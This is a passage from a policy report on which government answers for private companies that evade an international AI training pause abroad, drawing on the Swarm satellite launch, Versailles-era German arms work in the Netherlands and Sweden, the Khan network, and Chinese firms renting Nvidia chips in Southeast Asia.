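The treaty does not define "national activities" or the "appropriate" state. Aoki, Jah and Hobe note in *Authorization of Space Activities* that most states regulate both launches from their territory and launches by their citizens and companies elsewhere, but some regulate only one of these. A company launching abroad could therefore fall outside both countries' laws, with each government expecting the other to supervise it.

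### Swarm's four satellites

In January 2018 Swarm Technologies, a Californian start-up, put four tiny communications satellites called SpaceBees into orbit, weeks after the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had refused it permission. Each satellite was a quarter of the size of a standard "cubesat", according to *FCC Fines Swarm $900,000 for Unauthorized Smallsat Launch*. Gizmodo reports that the FCC thought them too small for the US military's surveillance network to detect routinely, which made it harder for other operators to avoid hitting them.

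Swarm launched its satellites anyway, on an Indian government rocket from an island off the Indian coast, as the Los Angeles Times' *‘Move fast and break things,’ satellite edition* (2018) describes. Fortune (2018) called Swarm the first company to launch satellites without authorisation from any government regulator.

The United States, as Swarm's home state, owed authorisation and continuing supervision. Its licensing system had produced the right decision. Supervision was weaker, since nobody stopped the satellites from being shipped to India or loaded onto the rocket, and Swarm admitted what it had done only after the FCC discovered it.

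India's position is harder to assess. Its own space agency carried out the launch, so India could not blame a private company for it. Under Article VII of the treaty, India would also have been liable if the satellites had damaged another country's property. But Article VI does not expressly require a launching state to check whether a foreign customer has a licence from its home country, and India could have argued that the United States was the "appropriate" state to supervise Swarm. Still, India could have stopped the launch with little effort by asking for proof of the FCC licence.

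In December 2018 Swarm settled the case. It admitted the violations, paid $900,000 and accepted a five-year compliance plan. The FCC also warned the rest of the industry that licences were mandatory. FCC commissioner Michael O'Rielly considered the penalty "probably not significant enough to deter" others, according to Via Satellite (2019). The FCC had authorised the launch of three more Swarm satellites before the settlement.

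No government appears to have accused the United States or India of breaking the space treaty. This is not very surprising, because the treaty does not prohibit small satellites. Direct responsibility makes a company's conduct count as the state's, but the state is in breach only if that conduct violates the treaty. A pause would forbid the training itself. If Article VI's rule applied to it, a secret run above the limit would immediately put the company's home state in breach, even if its regulator had refused permission, as the FCC did for the satellites.

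### Criminal law that follows citizens abroad

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, takes another approach. Under its Article VII, each state must prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing anything that the treaty forbids to states, and it must back the prohibition with criminal law. It must also extend that criminal law to its own nationals anywhere in the world, and it may not permit forbidden activity in any place under its control. Each state appoints a national authority to deal with the treaty's inspectorate and reports on the laws it has passed. (Security Council Resolution 1540 later asked all states for similar laws against weapons trafficking by private groups.)

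The duty to legislate matters because governments leave gaps in their laws. When members of the Aum Shinrikyo cult released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, Japan had no specific law against making it. The Japanese parliament passed one the following month.

Article VII lets the other Parties check whether a state has the required law and whom it covers, but it does not make a private chemist's crime an act of the state. A similar clause in a pause agreement would cover an American engineer who supervised a forbidden run from an office in Singapore.

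It would not necessarily cover the engineer's employer. The treaty's requirement to cover conduct abroad applies only to "natural persons", meaning human beings, so a state need not extend its criminal law to what its companies do in other countries. This matters more for AI than for chemical weapons, because companies can easily rent chips abroad. Drafters who borrowed Article VII would need to add companies, and probably their foreign subsidiaries.

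### A lab that defies its own government

Suppose a private lab in one Party has a licence for small training runs. Its managers want a frontier model, so they secretly start a run of 6 × 10^24 FLOP on 5,000 of the lab's own chips and tell inspectors that the machines are answering customers' questions. Three weeks later, with about a week of training left, an employee tells the government.

Whether the government has met a duty to prevent depends first on what it did before the run. By the time the pause began, it should have had a law banning such runs, with penalties large enough to deter them, and officials with the power to enter data centres and cut off the electricity. It should have known where the country's large clusters were and checked their use itself instead of relying on the labs' reports. It should also have followed up any warning signs, such as an earlier complaint from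 staff or a cluster that was busy at odd times. A government that had done all this and still been deceived would have a good defence.

The defence becomes much weaker if officials learn of the run and respond badly. They should stop it immediately, even if the lab's lawyers want to argue first, because the model will be finished in a week. They should then secure the weights, including partly trained versions and copies on other servers, so the lab cannot resume elsewhere. If the government keeps the model for its own use, it risks being held responsible for adopting the breach as well as for failing to prevent it.

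The government should also tell the other Party promptly and investigate. Albania's silence and its failure to hold an inquiry helped to convince the judges that it had known about the mines. A government that closed the lab and said nothing could create the same impression, but it would have a strong motive to stay silent if it feared that the other Party would leave the pause. The agreement could reduce this fear by setting a deadline for disclosure and giving the government time to fix the problem before the other Party may act.

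The penalty is also part of enforcement. At an illustrative rental price of $2 per chip per hour, four weeks on 5,000 chips would cost about $6.7 million. A fine the size of Swarm's would add around 13% to that bill, which a lab might willingly pay for a frontier model. Losing the model and its licence, or having its managers prosecuted, would be harder for a lab to treat as a business expense.

The same facts lead to different verdicts under the three kinds of rule.

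| What the government did | Duty to prevent | Chemical weapons model | Space model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned large runs and inspected well, but the lab deceived it | No breach | No breach | Breach |
| Banned large runs but never inspected | Breach | Arguable | Breach |
| Discovered the run and let it finish | Breach | Breach | Breach |
| Passed no ban, but no lab has yet trained above the limit | Probably no breach yet | Breach | Breach of the duty to require authorisation |

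The second row is arguable under the chemical weapons model because a state that never inspects has passed the required law, but may also have "permitted" what the law forbids. The models differ most on the first row. Under the space model, the government is in breach from the moment the lab crosses the limit, and stopping the run a week early only reduces what it has to put right. Under the other two, the government has kept its promise so far, and whether it continues to do so will depend largely on how its officials act in the days after the employee's call.

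## What happened when earlier arms limits were evaded through private firms abroad?

Private firms working abroad helped undermine three earlier efforts to limit arms: the disarmament of Germany after the First World War, the controls on nuclear technology, and the embargo on Iran's missile programme. In each case other governments knew a good deal about what the firms were doing, but they seldom held the firms' own governments responsible, usually for reasons that had little to do with the legal tests of attribution.

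### What the Versailles Treaty banned, and where

The Treaty of Versailles, signed in June 1919, limited Germany's army to 100,000 men and banned German tanks, military aircraft and submarines. Allied inspectors could go anywhere in Germany, and by 1924 they had visited nearly 7,000 factories. They had no right to inspect factories in the Netherlands or Sweden, so German arms makers had a reason to work there.

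Whether that work broke the treaty depended on each article's wording. The table draws on the military clauses in the Nuremberg Trials Project's *Part V. Military, Naval and Air Clauses* (1919) and the naval clauses in the U.S. State Department's *Section II.—Naval clauses (Art. 181 to 197)*.

| Article | What it required | Did it reach work abroad? |
|---|---|---|
| 168 | Arms production only in factories the Allies had approved; all others, including places of "design", to close | Arguable, since it names no territory |
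| 170 | No arms imports, and no manufacture for or export to foreign countries | It covered exports from Germany but did not mention factories elsewhere |
| 179 | Germany to stop its nationals leaving to join or instruct foreign forces | Yes for instructors, doubtful for civilian designers |
| 190 | "Germany is forbidden to construct or acquire any warships" except replacements | Yes, if the German state was the builder or buyer |
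| 191 | No "construction or acquisition of any submarine, even for commercial purposes", "in Germany" | Not on its face |

An earlier draft of Article 191 banned the "construction and acquisition" of submarines. The drafters changed "and" to "or", presumably so that nobody could claim that only doing both was forbidden, but they kept the words "in Germany". Read literally, the article allowed a German company to build a submarine in Rotterdam for a foreign navy. Article 190 had no geographical limit, but it bound the German state, so an accuser would have had to show that the company's work was attributable to the state.

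People disagreed at the time about what the treaty allowed. According to Papers Past's *German Submarines*, a British newspaper's Berlin correspondent wrote that it let German firms supply Russia with submarine parts, whether they worked in Germany or in neutral countries. This was plausible for work in neutral countries, but the claim about work in Germany is hard to reconcile with Article 192, which banned making naval war material there for foreign buyers.

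### A Dutch office for German submarines

In 1922 the German arms maker Krupp set up a company in the Netherlands called Ingenieurskantoor voor Scheepsbouw (IvS), or "engineering office for shipbuilding", and staffed it with submarine designers from its shipyard in Kiel. The prosecution's opening statement against Krupp's directors, in the Nuremberg Trials Project's *Transcript for NMT 10* (1947), quotes a company memorandum that gave the purpose of IvS as "the preservation and further implementation of German U-boat experiences". Krupp kept its connection with IvS secret.

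Foreign navies paid for much of Germany's practice at building submarines. Turkey bought two before 1927, and yards in Finland and Spain built others to IvS designs. *Disarmament in Perspective* (Burns and Urquidi, 1968), a history written for the US arms control agency, traces the later German fleet to these boats. A 750-ton submarine built at Cadiz became the model for U-25 and U-26, and 250-ton boats built in Finland were the prototypes for U-1 to U-24.

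The German navy knew about IvS from the start. Its chief, Admiral Behnke, approved the company because he wanted to keep a capable team of submarine designers together. How much the cabinet knew is less clear. *The fight of the Navy against Versailles 1919* (Schuessler, 1937), a secret history compiled by the navy, has a chapter on measures taken "behind the back of the Reich Government" between 1923 and 1927, according to the contents list reproduced by PHDN (1945). The same history dates the government's own management of secret rearmament from 1933. Yet Joseph Wirth, chancellor in 1921 and 1922, later reminded Krupp in a private letter that he had released public money to preserve German arms expertise.

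These records should be read with some caution because the navy and Krupp had reasons to boast. Burns and Urquidi accept a German admiral's testimony that the navy wrote its history to answer Nazis who thought it had not resisted the treaty hard enough. In 1940, Krupp told the armed forces about its sacrifices while asking for higher prices.

Under today's rules, the German navy's approval and funding would count as Germany's own acts, regardless of what the cabinet knew, because a navy is a state organ. An accuser would have needed proof that the navy directed the designers' work to attribute that work to Germany as well. The best evidence was in German files that the Allies captured two decades later.

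### Krupp's guns in Sweden

Krupp made a similar arrangement for artillery with Bofors, a Swedish arms firm. Krupp shared its knowledge of gun steel and licensed Bofors to copy its designs, except those the German government classed as secret. In return, Krupp's staff could enter the Swedish works at any time. Saab's *Artillery pieces and combat vehicles*, a company history, describes how Bofors offered to take over orders that the treaty prevented Krupp from filling, including guns for the Netherlands and Denmark.

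Krupp passed what it learned to the German defence ministry and brought German officers to Sweden to watch firing tests. Krupp and the ministry had secretly agreed in January 1922 to develop guns together. They deliberately left this as a gentlemen's agreement, so an outsider who obtained all of Krupp's contracts would not have found it.

The Swedish parliament ended the arrangement in 1935 with a law against foreign capital in Swedish arms companies, and Krupp's staff returned to Essen. Sweden could regulate a factory on its own soil whoever controlled it, so it did not need to decide whether Krupp was acting for Germany. By then, however, Germany was rearming openly and had much less need of a factory in Sweden.

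### What London and Paris did with the evidence

The work abroad was not well hidden. In January 1929 an Allied committee under the French marshal Ferdinand Foch found a German firm, Rohrbach, advertising military aircraft in its catalogue. The firm planned to build them at its Copenhagen branch. Foch considered this a violation because Rohrbach was a German firm operating under German law. His reasoning is an early version of the argument that a company's home state should answer for its foreign sites. By then British diplomats were refusing to join protests about such cases because they held that supervising German disarmament had become the League of Nations' job.

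British intelligence reached similar conclusions about the facts. In January 1930 General Milne, the head of the British army, reported that using foreign firms to evade the limits was "accepted policy" in Germany, mainly for experimental designs. He had information about work in four countries, including the Netherlands and Sweden. But he did not think the German army threatened the peace of Europe.

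In the summer of 1933 the French government compiled a dossier on German rearmament and asked Britain to check it. The British War Office agreed with about 90% of it. The Foreign Office delayed its reply for months because it feared that an accusation would wreck the disarmament conference in Geneva. In December the foreign secretary, John Simon, gave another reason, which was that Britain's information came largely from secret sources and was not the kind it would be willing to offer as proof. In January 1934 Britain warned France that taking the matter to the League of Nations would bring the two governments into direct conflict, and France apparently dropped it.

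Germany denied that work by private firms abroad broke the letter of the treaty, although Burns and Urquidi found that the armed services had subsidised most of these ventures. Nobody tested the argument in court. Hitler repudiated the treaty's military limits in March 1935, and on 18 June Britain signed an agreement that let Germany build a fleet 35% as large as Britain's, and a submarine force up to 45% as large. The U.S. State Department notes that this nullified the naval clauses between the two countries. The first new German submarine entered service eleven days after the signing, and twelve were in service by October.

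The treaty still had an effect. Burns and Urquidi found no mass production of weapons in the 1920s, and they judge that the Allies had largely succeeded in disarming Germany. The foreign sites mainly reduced the time Germany needed to rearm once it chose to. A government could gain the same advantage if an AI pause emptied its data centres at home but let its best training teams keep practising abroad.

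### A Pakistani scientist's nuclear business

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands in the early 1970s for a contractor to Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium in centrifuges. He took centrifuge designs to Pakistan and ran the government laboratory that enriched uranium for the country's nuclear weapons. He also built a private network of suppliers that sold enrichment technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya.

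The Libyan order shows how the network divided its work. Buhary Syed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai, arranged for Scomi Precision Engineering, a Malaysian firm, to make centrifuge parts. A Swiss engineer helped supervise the work. Scomi shipped the parts to a trading firm in Dubai and later said it had thought they were for the oil and gas industry. Malaysian police accepted this explanation. A factory that receives drawings for only one set of precision parts may well not know what the whole machine does.

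In October 2003 American and British intelligence services tracked a shipment from Dubai on a German-owned vessel, the BBC China. With the owner's cooperation, the authorities diverted the ship to the Italian port of Taranto, where they removed five containers of centrifuge parts. Libya announced in December that it would give up its nuclear weapons programme, then handed over documents and equipment that exposed much of the network.

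Pakistan's government denied any involvement. On 4 February 2004 Khan confessed on television and said that the government had never authorised the sales. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day. Pakistan confined Khan to his home but would not let foreign investigators question him directly. In 2008 Khan withdrew his confession and claimed that the army had known about a shipment of centrifuges to North Korea. A court lifted most of the restrictions on him the following year.

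Khan's position makes attribution unusually difficult. He headed a state laboratory until 2001, so anything he did in that role counts as Pakistan's act, even if he disobeyed orders, but his private business does not. Some of the centrifuges he supplied came from Pakistan's programme, which suggests that he was using his office. But he also made deals through private middlemen for private profit, and he continued after leaving the laboratory. Settling the question would have required interviewing him freely.

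Even proof of a government order would not have shown that Pakistan breached the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, because Pakistan never joined it and so had not promised under it to withhold the technology. Libya and Iran had joined and were violating their own obligations by hiding the work.

The United States had political reasons not to press the point, since it depended on Pakistan for the war in Afghanistan and the pursuit of al-Qaeda. It publicly accepted Musharraf's assurances and, a few months after the pardon, named Pakistan a "major non-NATO ally", a status that gives easier access to American military equipment.

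### Resolution 1540

The Khan affair showed that a network could operate in several countries without clearly breaking the law in all of them. On 28 April 2004 the UN Security Council responded with Resolution 1540, which binds every UN member, including those outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Pakistan, then a Council member, voted for it.

The resolution covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, as well as missiles and other delivery systems. It bars states from supporting private actors who seek such weapons, and requires states to pass and enforce laws that forbid private actors to make, acquire or transfer them. States must also secure sensitive materials and control exports, goods passing through their ports, and the financing and transport of sales. The transit rules would have applied to Dubai, and the export controls to the Malaysian factory.

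Like the duty to prevent, this makes each state answerable for its own controls, not for the smuggler's act. The standard is loose. Laws must be "appropriate" and "effective", but the resolution sets no minimum penalty and creates no inspectorate. Governments report on their measures to a committee. The resolution also does not expressly require a state to punish its citizens for what they do abroad. Pakistan's export control law of September 2004 went further by covering Pakistanis working in other countries.

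Other countries moved more slowly. The United Arab Emirates passed a general export control law in 2007 and Malaysia in 2010, six years after the resolution. A pause that relied on every host country passing similar laws for rented chips could face the same delay, while a training run takes only weeks or months.

### The trader in Dalian

The United States accused Li Fangwei, a Chinese businessman also known as Karl Lee, of supplying Iran's missile programme with special metals, graphite and guidance components. Li worked from the Chinese port of Dalian. The US Treasury imposed sanctions on his main company, LIMMT, in 2006, and prosecutors in Manhattan charged him in 2009 with using false names to move money through New York banks. Li told reporters in 2013 that his trade was legitimate.

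Leaked State Department cables show that American diplomats had meanwhile been giving Beijing details of companies and shipments and urging it to investigate, stop the goods and enforce its export controls. Chinese officials often replied that they would look into a case or that they needed more precise information. That left Washington with a version of Simon's problem, because details that would help an honest investigator could also show a smuggler which of his contacts to replace.

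In April 2014 the United States unsealed a federal indictment alleging that Li had used a network of front companies to make more than 165 dollar transactions, worth about $8.5 million, after the 2006 sanctions. Washington seized almost $7 million from the front companies' accounts with American banks and offered up to $5 million for information leading to Li's arrest. China's foreign ministry objected to the United States using its domestic law to punish Chinese companies and individuals, and said this would harm cooperation against weapons proliferation. The two countries have no extradition treaty, and China did not hand Li over.

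Washington did not have to show that Li was working for the Chinese government for any of this, because China already had a duty to control him. It had voted for Resolution 1540 and for Resolution 1737 of December 2006, which required states to stop supplies for Iran's nuclear and missile programmes. Resolution 1737 covered sales from a state's territory "or by their nationals", so China's obligation would have applied even if Li had sold from an office in Dubai. But for goods outside the resolution's control lists, the ban applied only if the exporting state determined that they would contribute to the forbidden programmes. China could therefore avoid having to block those goods by not making that determination.

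### Why attribution decided so little

In Germany's case, better proof of attribution would probably not have changed the outcome, because Britain already agreed with most of the French evidence and was avoiding a formal accusation for diplomatic reasons. In Pakistan's case, attribution might have mattered if Pakistan had joined a treaty, but the United States wanted Pakistan's help too much to insist on an answer. In Li's case, the United States could complain about China's supervision without proving that China directed him, so the dispute was about whether China was willing to act on American information.

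The home state's willingness seems to best explain how long each evasion lasted, while politics explains why other governments tolerated it. When anyone interrupted the business, it was usually a government that could reach the factory, the cargo or the money. Sweden closed its arms industry to Krupp, containers were removed from the BBC China in Italy, and American courts froze dollars in New York. For AI, the corresponding points of control would be the data centre, the chips and the payments for them.

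Three famous failures are a biased sample. If a ministry privately calls a company and the company drops a sale, historians may find no trial or leaked cable. Home states may therefore restrain their firms more often than these cases suggest.

Governments would also face different political pressures under a reciprocal pause. Many British officials thought Versailles unfairly harsh and did not feel threatened by a few foreign prototypes, so they lost little by tolerating them. A government that had shut down its own frontier training would lose more with each month it tolerated a breach. It would have less reason than Simon to ignore a dossier, and might be tempted to act on a weak one.

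## Whose conduct do the draft AI pause agreements make governments answer for?

The most detailed draft AI pause agreement requires each Party to stop over-limit training by "any entity within its jurisdiction", but it does not define "jurisdiction", which can mean a state's territory, its nationals or whatever it controls. The Versailles Treaty's submarine clause had a similar weakness, because the words "in Germany" left German designers free to work in the Netherlands.

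Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published this draft in November 2025 as an illustration for negotiators and experts to revise. Other researchers already build on it. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, for example, Finke (2026) assumes a similar cap on training when asking how a pause should end.

### What each Party promises about training

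Article II sets a limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training of models that existed before the agreement, in addition to its limits of 10^22 FLOP for monitoring and 10^24 FLOP for a general ban. The limit on further training exists because many powerful models are already public. Scher and colleagues think governments cannot stop people from using them but can stop large modifications to them. A cluster of 5,000 H100 chips, working at half its peak speed, would pass 10^23 FLOP in about eleven hours.

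Under Article IV, a Party must not conduct over-limit training itself or permit any entity within its jurisdiction to do so, so an accuser need not prove that the government ordered a company's run. Before any run above 10^22 FLOP, the Party must send the code, the data and an estimate of the total FLOP to the Coalition Technical Body (CTB), the international authority the draft would create. American and Chinese inspectors at the training site must then approve the run in writing.

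How hard a government must try is less clear, because the verbs differ between articles. Each Party "prohibits and prevents" the development of superintelligence within its "borders and jurisdictions" under Article I, but need only "not permit" training above the limit under Article IV. Under Article V, it "ensures" that every cluster with more computing power than sixteen H100s is in a declared facility, but need only make "reasonable efforts" to notice new clusters.

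A government deceived by a company could fairly argue that it had not permitted the training run. It would have more trouble with Article I, because it had failed to prevent the run. The two articles overlap, since Article II presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without the CTB's authorisation is trying to create superintelligence. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes Article I as a ban on "permitting others within their jurisdiction" to work towards superintelligence, so MIRI may not have intended the stricter duty to prevent such work.

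### Three meanings of "jurisdiction"

In the earlier example, a Chinese technology group's Singaporean subsidiary rents chips in Malaysia. If only China and the United States joined the pause, Singapore and Malaysia would be outside it. They would also be outside the wider membership that Finke assumes, which consists of China and the NATO countries.

Even if jurisdiction means territory, China could be responsible for a training run on chips in Malaysia, because the words "within its jurisdiction" in Article IV describe the entity, not the run. If staff at the group's head office in Shenzhen launch and supervise the run, China is arguably permitting an entity on its own territory to conduct it. The group could avoid this by moving the team to Singapore and letting the subsidiary do all the work. The parent would still be paying, but Article IV does not forbid paying for somebody else's run.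 China would not have to declare the Malaysian cluster either, because Article V requires it to declare only clusters within its own jurisdiction.

**Nationality.** States can make laws for their nationals abroad, and companies have nationalities too. On this reading, China would have to stop a company registered in Shenzhen from training in Malaysia, even if the whole team worked there. Subsidiaries are a harder case. In *Barcelona Traction* (1970), the International Court of Justice linked a company's nationality to the country where it is incorporated and has its registered office, not to its shareholders' nationality. A subsidiary incorporated in Singapore would therefore normally be Singaporean, even if its Chinese parent owned every share.

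**Control.** Human rights courts have found that a state can have jurisdiction over places abroad that it effectively controls, as Turkey did in northern Cyprus. This standard would cover a data centre on a Chinese military base abroad, but not a commercial one in Malaysia. American sanctions law uses a broader idea of control. The embargo on Cuba treats foreign companies that Americans own or control as "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States". If a pause agreement used "control" in this sense, China would have to answer for the Singaporean subsidiary, and the United States for its own companies' foreign subsidiaries.

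Host states might object, as Canada and the European Union did when they passed laws forbidding companies there to comply with the Cuban rules. Even a government that may regulate conduct abroad generally cannot send its police into another country without that country's permission. China could order the parent in Shenzhen to stop the run and punish it for refusing, but it could not switch off the machines in Malaysia.

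The draft's wording gives some support to a reading that extends beyond a Party's territory. Article I would not need to mention both borders and jurisdictions if they meant the same thing, and other articles use "territory" when they mean a place. The agreement's purpose also favours a broad reading, since Scher and colleagues consider superintelligence a threat to everybody wherever someone builds it. Article I also forbids a Party to "permit activities that materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence), with no mention of place. An accuser could argue that China permits the Malaysian run if it knows about it and takes no action against the parent company.

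However, when states take on duties to police companies abroad, they usually spell them out rather than leave them implied. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which is not yet in force, has separate clauses for a state's territory and other places under its jurisdiction, for places under its control, and for its nationals anywhere. The clause on nationals, like the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention, covers only human beings. A lawyer for China could point out that the AI draft has no comparable list.

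The nationality reading seems defensible for a Chinese company that trains abroad in its own name, but it is much weaker for a foreign subsidiary unless the text expressly covers one. If the two governments disagreed, the dispute could go to the draft's Executive Council. The Council would initially consist of only the United States and China and would need consensus to act, so either could presumably block a finding against itself. They could also settle the question by amending the agreement, since amendments take effect once the Council's members agree.

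Under the nationality reading, a Chinese company that wanted to do a smaller run in Malaysia, such as one using 10^23 FLOP on a new model, would need approval from inspectors at the site. If Malaysia refused to admit them, China could not lawfully let the run go ahead, even though the same run might be acceptable in Shenzhen.

How much this matters depends partly on how many companies train through foreign subsidiaries. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* argues that no dense network of subsidiaries and joint ventures has yet formed around model training, and that the relevant companies are few and close to their governments. If so, negotiators could cover most of today's developers by naming them. But the essay also says that American firms responded to tariffs and export controls by rerouting their business instead of leaving China. A pause that applied only within national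 borders would give AI companies a similar reason to build such a network.

### The duty to report and halt

Article IV also requires a government that learns of a forbidden run to report it to the CTB and to halt it if it is still going. The run may resume only with the CTB's approval. These duties apply whether the government learns of the run through its own checks "or otherwise", so a tip from a rival's spies would presumably be enough.

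This clause does not contain the words "within its jurisdiction". Read literally, it would require China to report and halt any run it discovered, even one by an American lab in Texas. The duty to halt cannot extend that far, because a government can halt a run only where it has some power over the site or the company. A more sensible reading would limit the clause to entities within the Party's jurisdiction, like the rest of the paragraph, but China could then stay silent about its group's run in Malaysia if the subsidiary did not count as within its jurisdiction. The two duties would work better with different limits, since a government can report a run wherever it is.

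The clause also sets no deadline for the report, so a government could investigate for weeks before telling anyone and still claim to have complied. Scher and colleagues do set time limits elsewhere. A Party has 36 hours to acknowledge another's complaint and five days to answer it, and it must give 14 days' notice before moving chips. If the run had already finished, the government would only have to report it, because the clause does not require anyone to secure or delete the weights.

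An honest government might also hesitate to report to the CTB, because its rival would receive the report. Under Article X, the CTB passes everything it receives to the United States and China. *Article IV*, on the website for the 2025 superintelligence book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contains another version of the clause. In that version, the international authority would keep information about declared runs to itself unless it found a violation, and would then give every Party enough information to judge. Neither version treats a prompt report as a defence, so a government that reported its own company could be supplying evidence that it had failed to prevent the run.

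### Helping with research in another country

The draft reaches furthest abroad in Article VIII, which restricts research such as work on methods for training powerful models with far less computation. Each Party must prohibit and prevent the most dangerous research "by any entity within its jurisdiction", which raises the same question as the training clause. But paragraph 4, which has no geographical limit, also bars Parties from assisting, encouraging or sharing such research, and it mentions funding, hosting, supervising, teaching and publishing.

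Scher and colleagues wrote paragraph 4 to cover projects divided between countries, such as when a company in one country hires an employee in a second to operate chips in a third. They want each state to be responsible for preventing the part of the work in its own jurisdiction. The company's country would have to stop the funding, the employee's country the supervision, and the third country the hosting. Nobody would need to decide which country was the project's true home. This solution is attractive, but it works fully only if all three countries have joined.

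Paragraph 4 binds only the Parties themselves. A ministry that pays for forbidden research abroad breaks the rule, but a private company's payment is not normally the state's own act. In a post about countries outside the agreement, MIRI describes the ban more broadly, as binding "Parties and their persons" anywhere and covering "offshored" labs. To match that description, the draft needs to add "and their persons" or a clause requiring each Party to forbid its people and companies to assist such research.

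Paragraph 4 is also limited to research and does not cover training as such. Suppose the Singaporean subsidiary trains a model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP by using a well-known method on more chips. The run is six times the limit, but it may involve no improvement in methods and so no restricted research. In that case, the group in Shenzhen could finance it without breaching even a corrected version of paragraph 4. The simplest fix would be to add over-limit training to the activities that nobody may assist.

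Article VI would close part of this route by restricting the sale and transfer of chips to countries outside the agreement, but it does not cover the rental of chips already there. In their notes on the article, Scher and colleagues consider the opposite case, in which outsiders rent chips inside member states. The CTB would monitor those chips, so a foreign customer could not escape the limits by operating from outside the agreement.

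### Other proposals

Other proposals start from the model, the country or national law. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which would require rigorous oversight of development above a compute threshold. Auditors would examine the model and the developer's security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

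Under this treaty as outlined in the abstract, the size of the run triggers oversight, but the abstract does not specify whether that oversight falls to the developer's country or the data centre's. For the run in Malaysia, the institutes would need a rule on which of them acts first. Otherwise several could claim the case, or each could leave it to another. An audit of the developer's governance would at least give auditors a reason to ask about foreign subsidiaries, which an inspection of one data centre might miss.

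A 2023 proposal by Trager and colleagues, which Scholefield and colleagues review, would have an international body certify countries instead of companies. A country whose regulation fell short would lose access to trade in AI products and chips. This gives host states a strong reason to supervise foreign customers, but gives home states less reason to supervise their companies abroad.

*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan by Andrea Miotti, Tolga Bilge and two co-authors, starts with laws and institutions that each country would adopt itself, then adds an international oversight system. In the first phase, each country's own law would determine whether its companies were covered abroad. The United States might include foreign subsidiaries, as its Cuba embargo does, while China might cover only its own territory. Under a reciprocal pause, the side with the broader law would soon complain about the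 difference, though friendly regulators might tolerate it in other settings.

The treaty language that Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) defines compute as the resources used to train, validate, deploy and run AI, so the term covers more than training. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Miotti and Wasil suggested a threshold of 10^21 FLOP, a thousandth of the threshold in MIRI's general ban. MIRI's team estimates that sixteen H100s need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, so they would pass 10^21 in less than a day. At that threshold, a government that had to monitor its companies abroad would need to include small foreign offices as well as large labs.

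The table compares MIRI's two main bans with the test ban treaty, whose drafters stated its reach more fully.

| Whose conduct | MIRI draft: training | MIRI draft: research | Test ban treaty (1996) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government's own acts | Forbidden anywhere | Forbidden anywhere | Forbidden anywhere |
| Its companies at home | Must not permit | Must prohibit and prevent | Must prohibit and prevent |
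| Its companies abroad | Depends on "jurisdiction"; foreign subsidiaries probably not covered | Same doubt, though MIRI wants to cover offshore labs | Covers individual nationals anywhere, but companies only in places under the state's jurisdiction or control |
| Foreign companies on its soil | Must not permit | Must prohibit and prevent | Must prohibit and prevent |
| Assistance to others | No specific ban | Government must not assist; private help is unclear | Government must not cause, encourage or take part |

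## Which government answers when a company trains on rented chips abroad?

No settled rule determines which government is responsible when a company trains on rented chips abroad. The company's home state, the state hosting the data centre and the state that supplied the chips may each have had some power to stop the training run, and each can plausibly argue that another was better placed to stop it. Chinese companies have rented chips abroad for AI work since at least 2024, so a pause would face this problem from the start.

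### What Chinese companies rent

In March 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (Huang and Lin, 2025) reports that the drives held 80 terabytes of training data, which could have taken months to send over the internet. The engineers' employer, an unnamed Chinese AI developer, had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre. The engineers later took home several hundred gigabytes of results, including the model's weights.

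In July 2024 the developer had used the same data centre through a Singaporean subsidiary. Nvidia and its vendors then began to audit customers more strictly, and the data centre asked the developer to work through a Malaysian company instead. The developer registered one in Kuala Lumpur, with three Malaysian directors and an offshore holding company as its parent.

Much larger companies do the same. Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in data centres across Southeast Asia in late 2025, according to *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips*, a Financial Times report based on unnamed sources and carried by The Irish Times. Chinese demand has fuelled a data-centre boom in Singapore and Malaysia. Chinese companies training abroad typically lease from non-Chinese owners. DeepSeek was an exception and trained in China, because it had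 stockpiled Nvidia chips there before the American export bans.

ByteDance has leased servers in Malaysia from Aolani Cloud since February 2025, according to The Decoder. In March 2026 the two companies were planning a much larger cluster of about 36,000 Nvidia Blackwell B200 chips. The Standard's *China's ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips* puts the cluster's cost at more than $2.5 billion and the value of Aolani's hardware at the time at about $100 million. ByteDance was also considering more than 7,000 B200s in Indonesia, according to Tom's Hardware.

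INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai, uses about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Jakarta. PC Gamer reports that Nvidia sold them to Aivres, a Silicon Valley server maker, which sold them in 32 racks to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat for around $100 million. Inspur, a Chinese company on a US trade blacklist, owns a third of Aivres's parent. Tom's Hardware notes that lawyers nonetheless considered the arrangement legal because the chips stayed in Indonesia.

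Tencent's deal is the best known and the most often simplified. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes it as a $1.2 billion contract, struck in December 2025, for 15,000 B200s from a Japanese cloud provider. But the Financial Times report quoted by Wccftech says only that Tencent gets "a significant portion" of the 15,000 chips, through a third party. The provider, Datasection, placed the chips in Osaka and Sydney, according to Stocktwits' *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Reach China's Tencent Via Japanese Cloud Service*. They are probably not all B200s, since *Inventec wins Datasection server deal to supply first B300 AI supercluster* (Lee and Chen) reports that Datasection ordered 10,000 of the newer B300s for Sydney.

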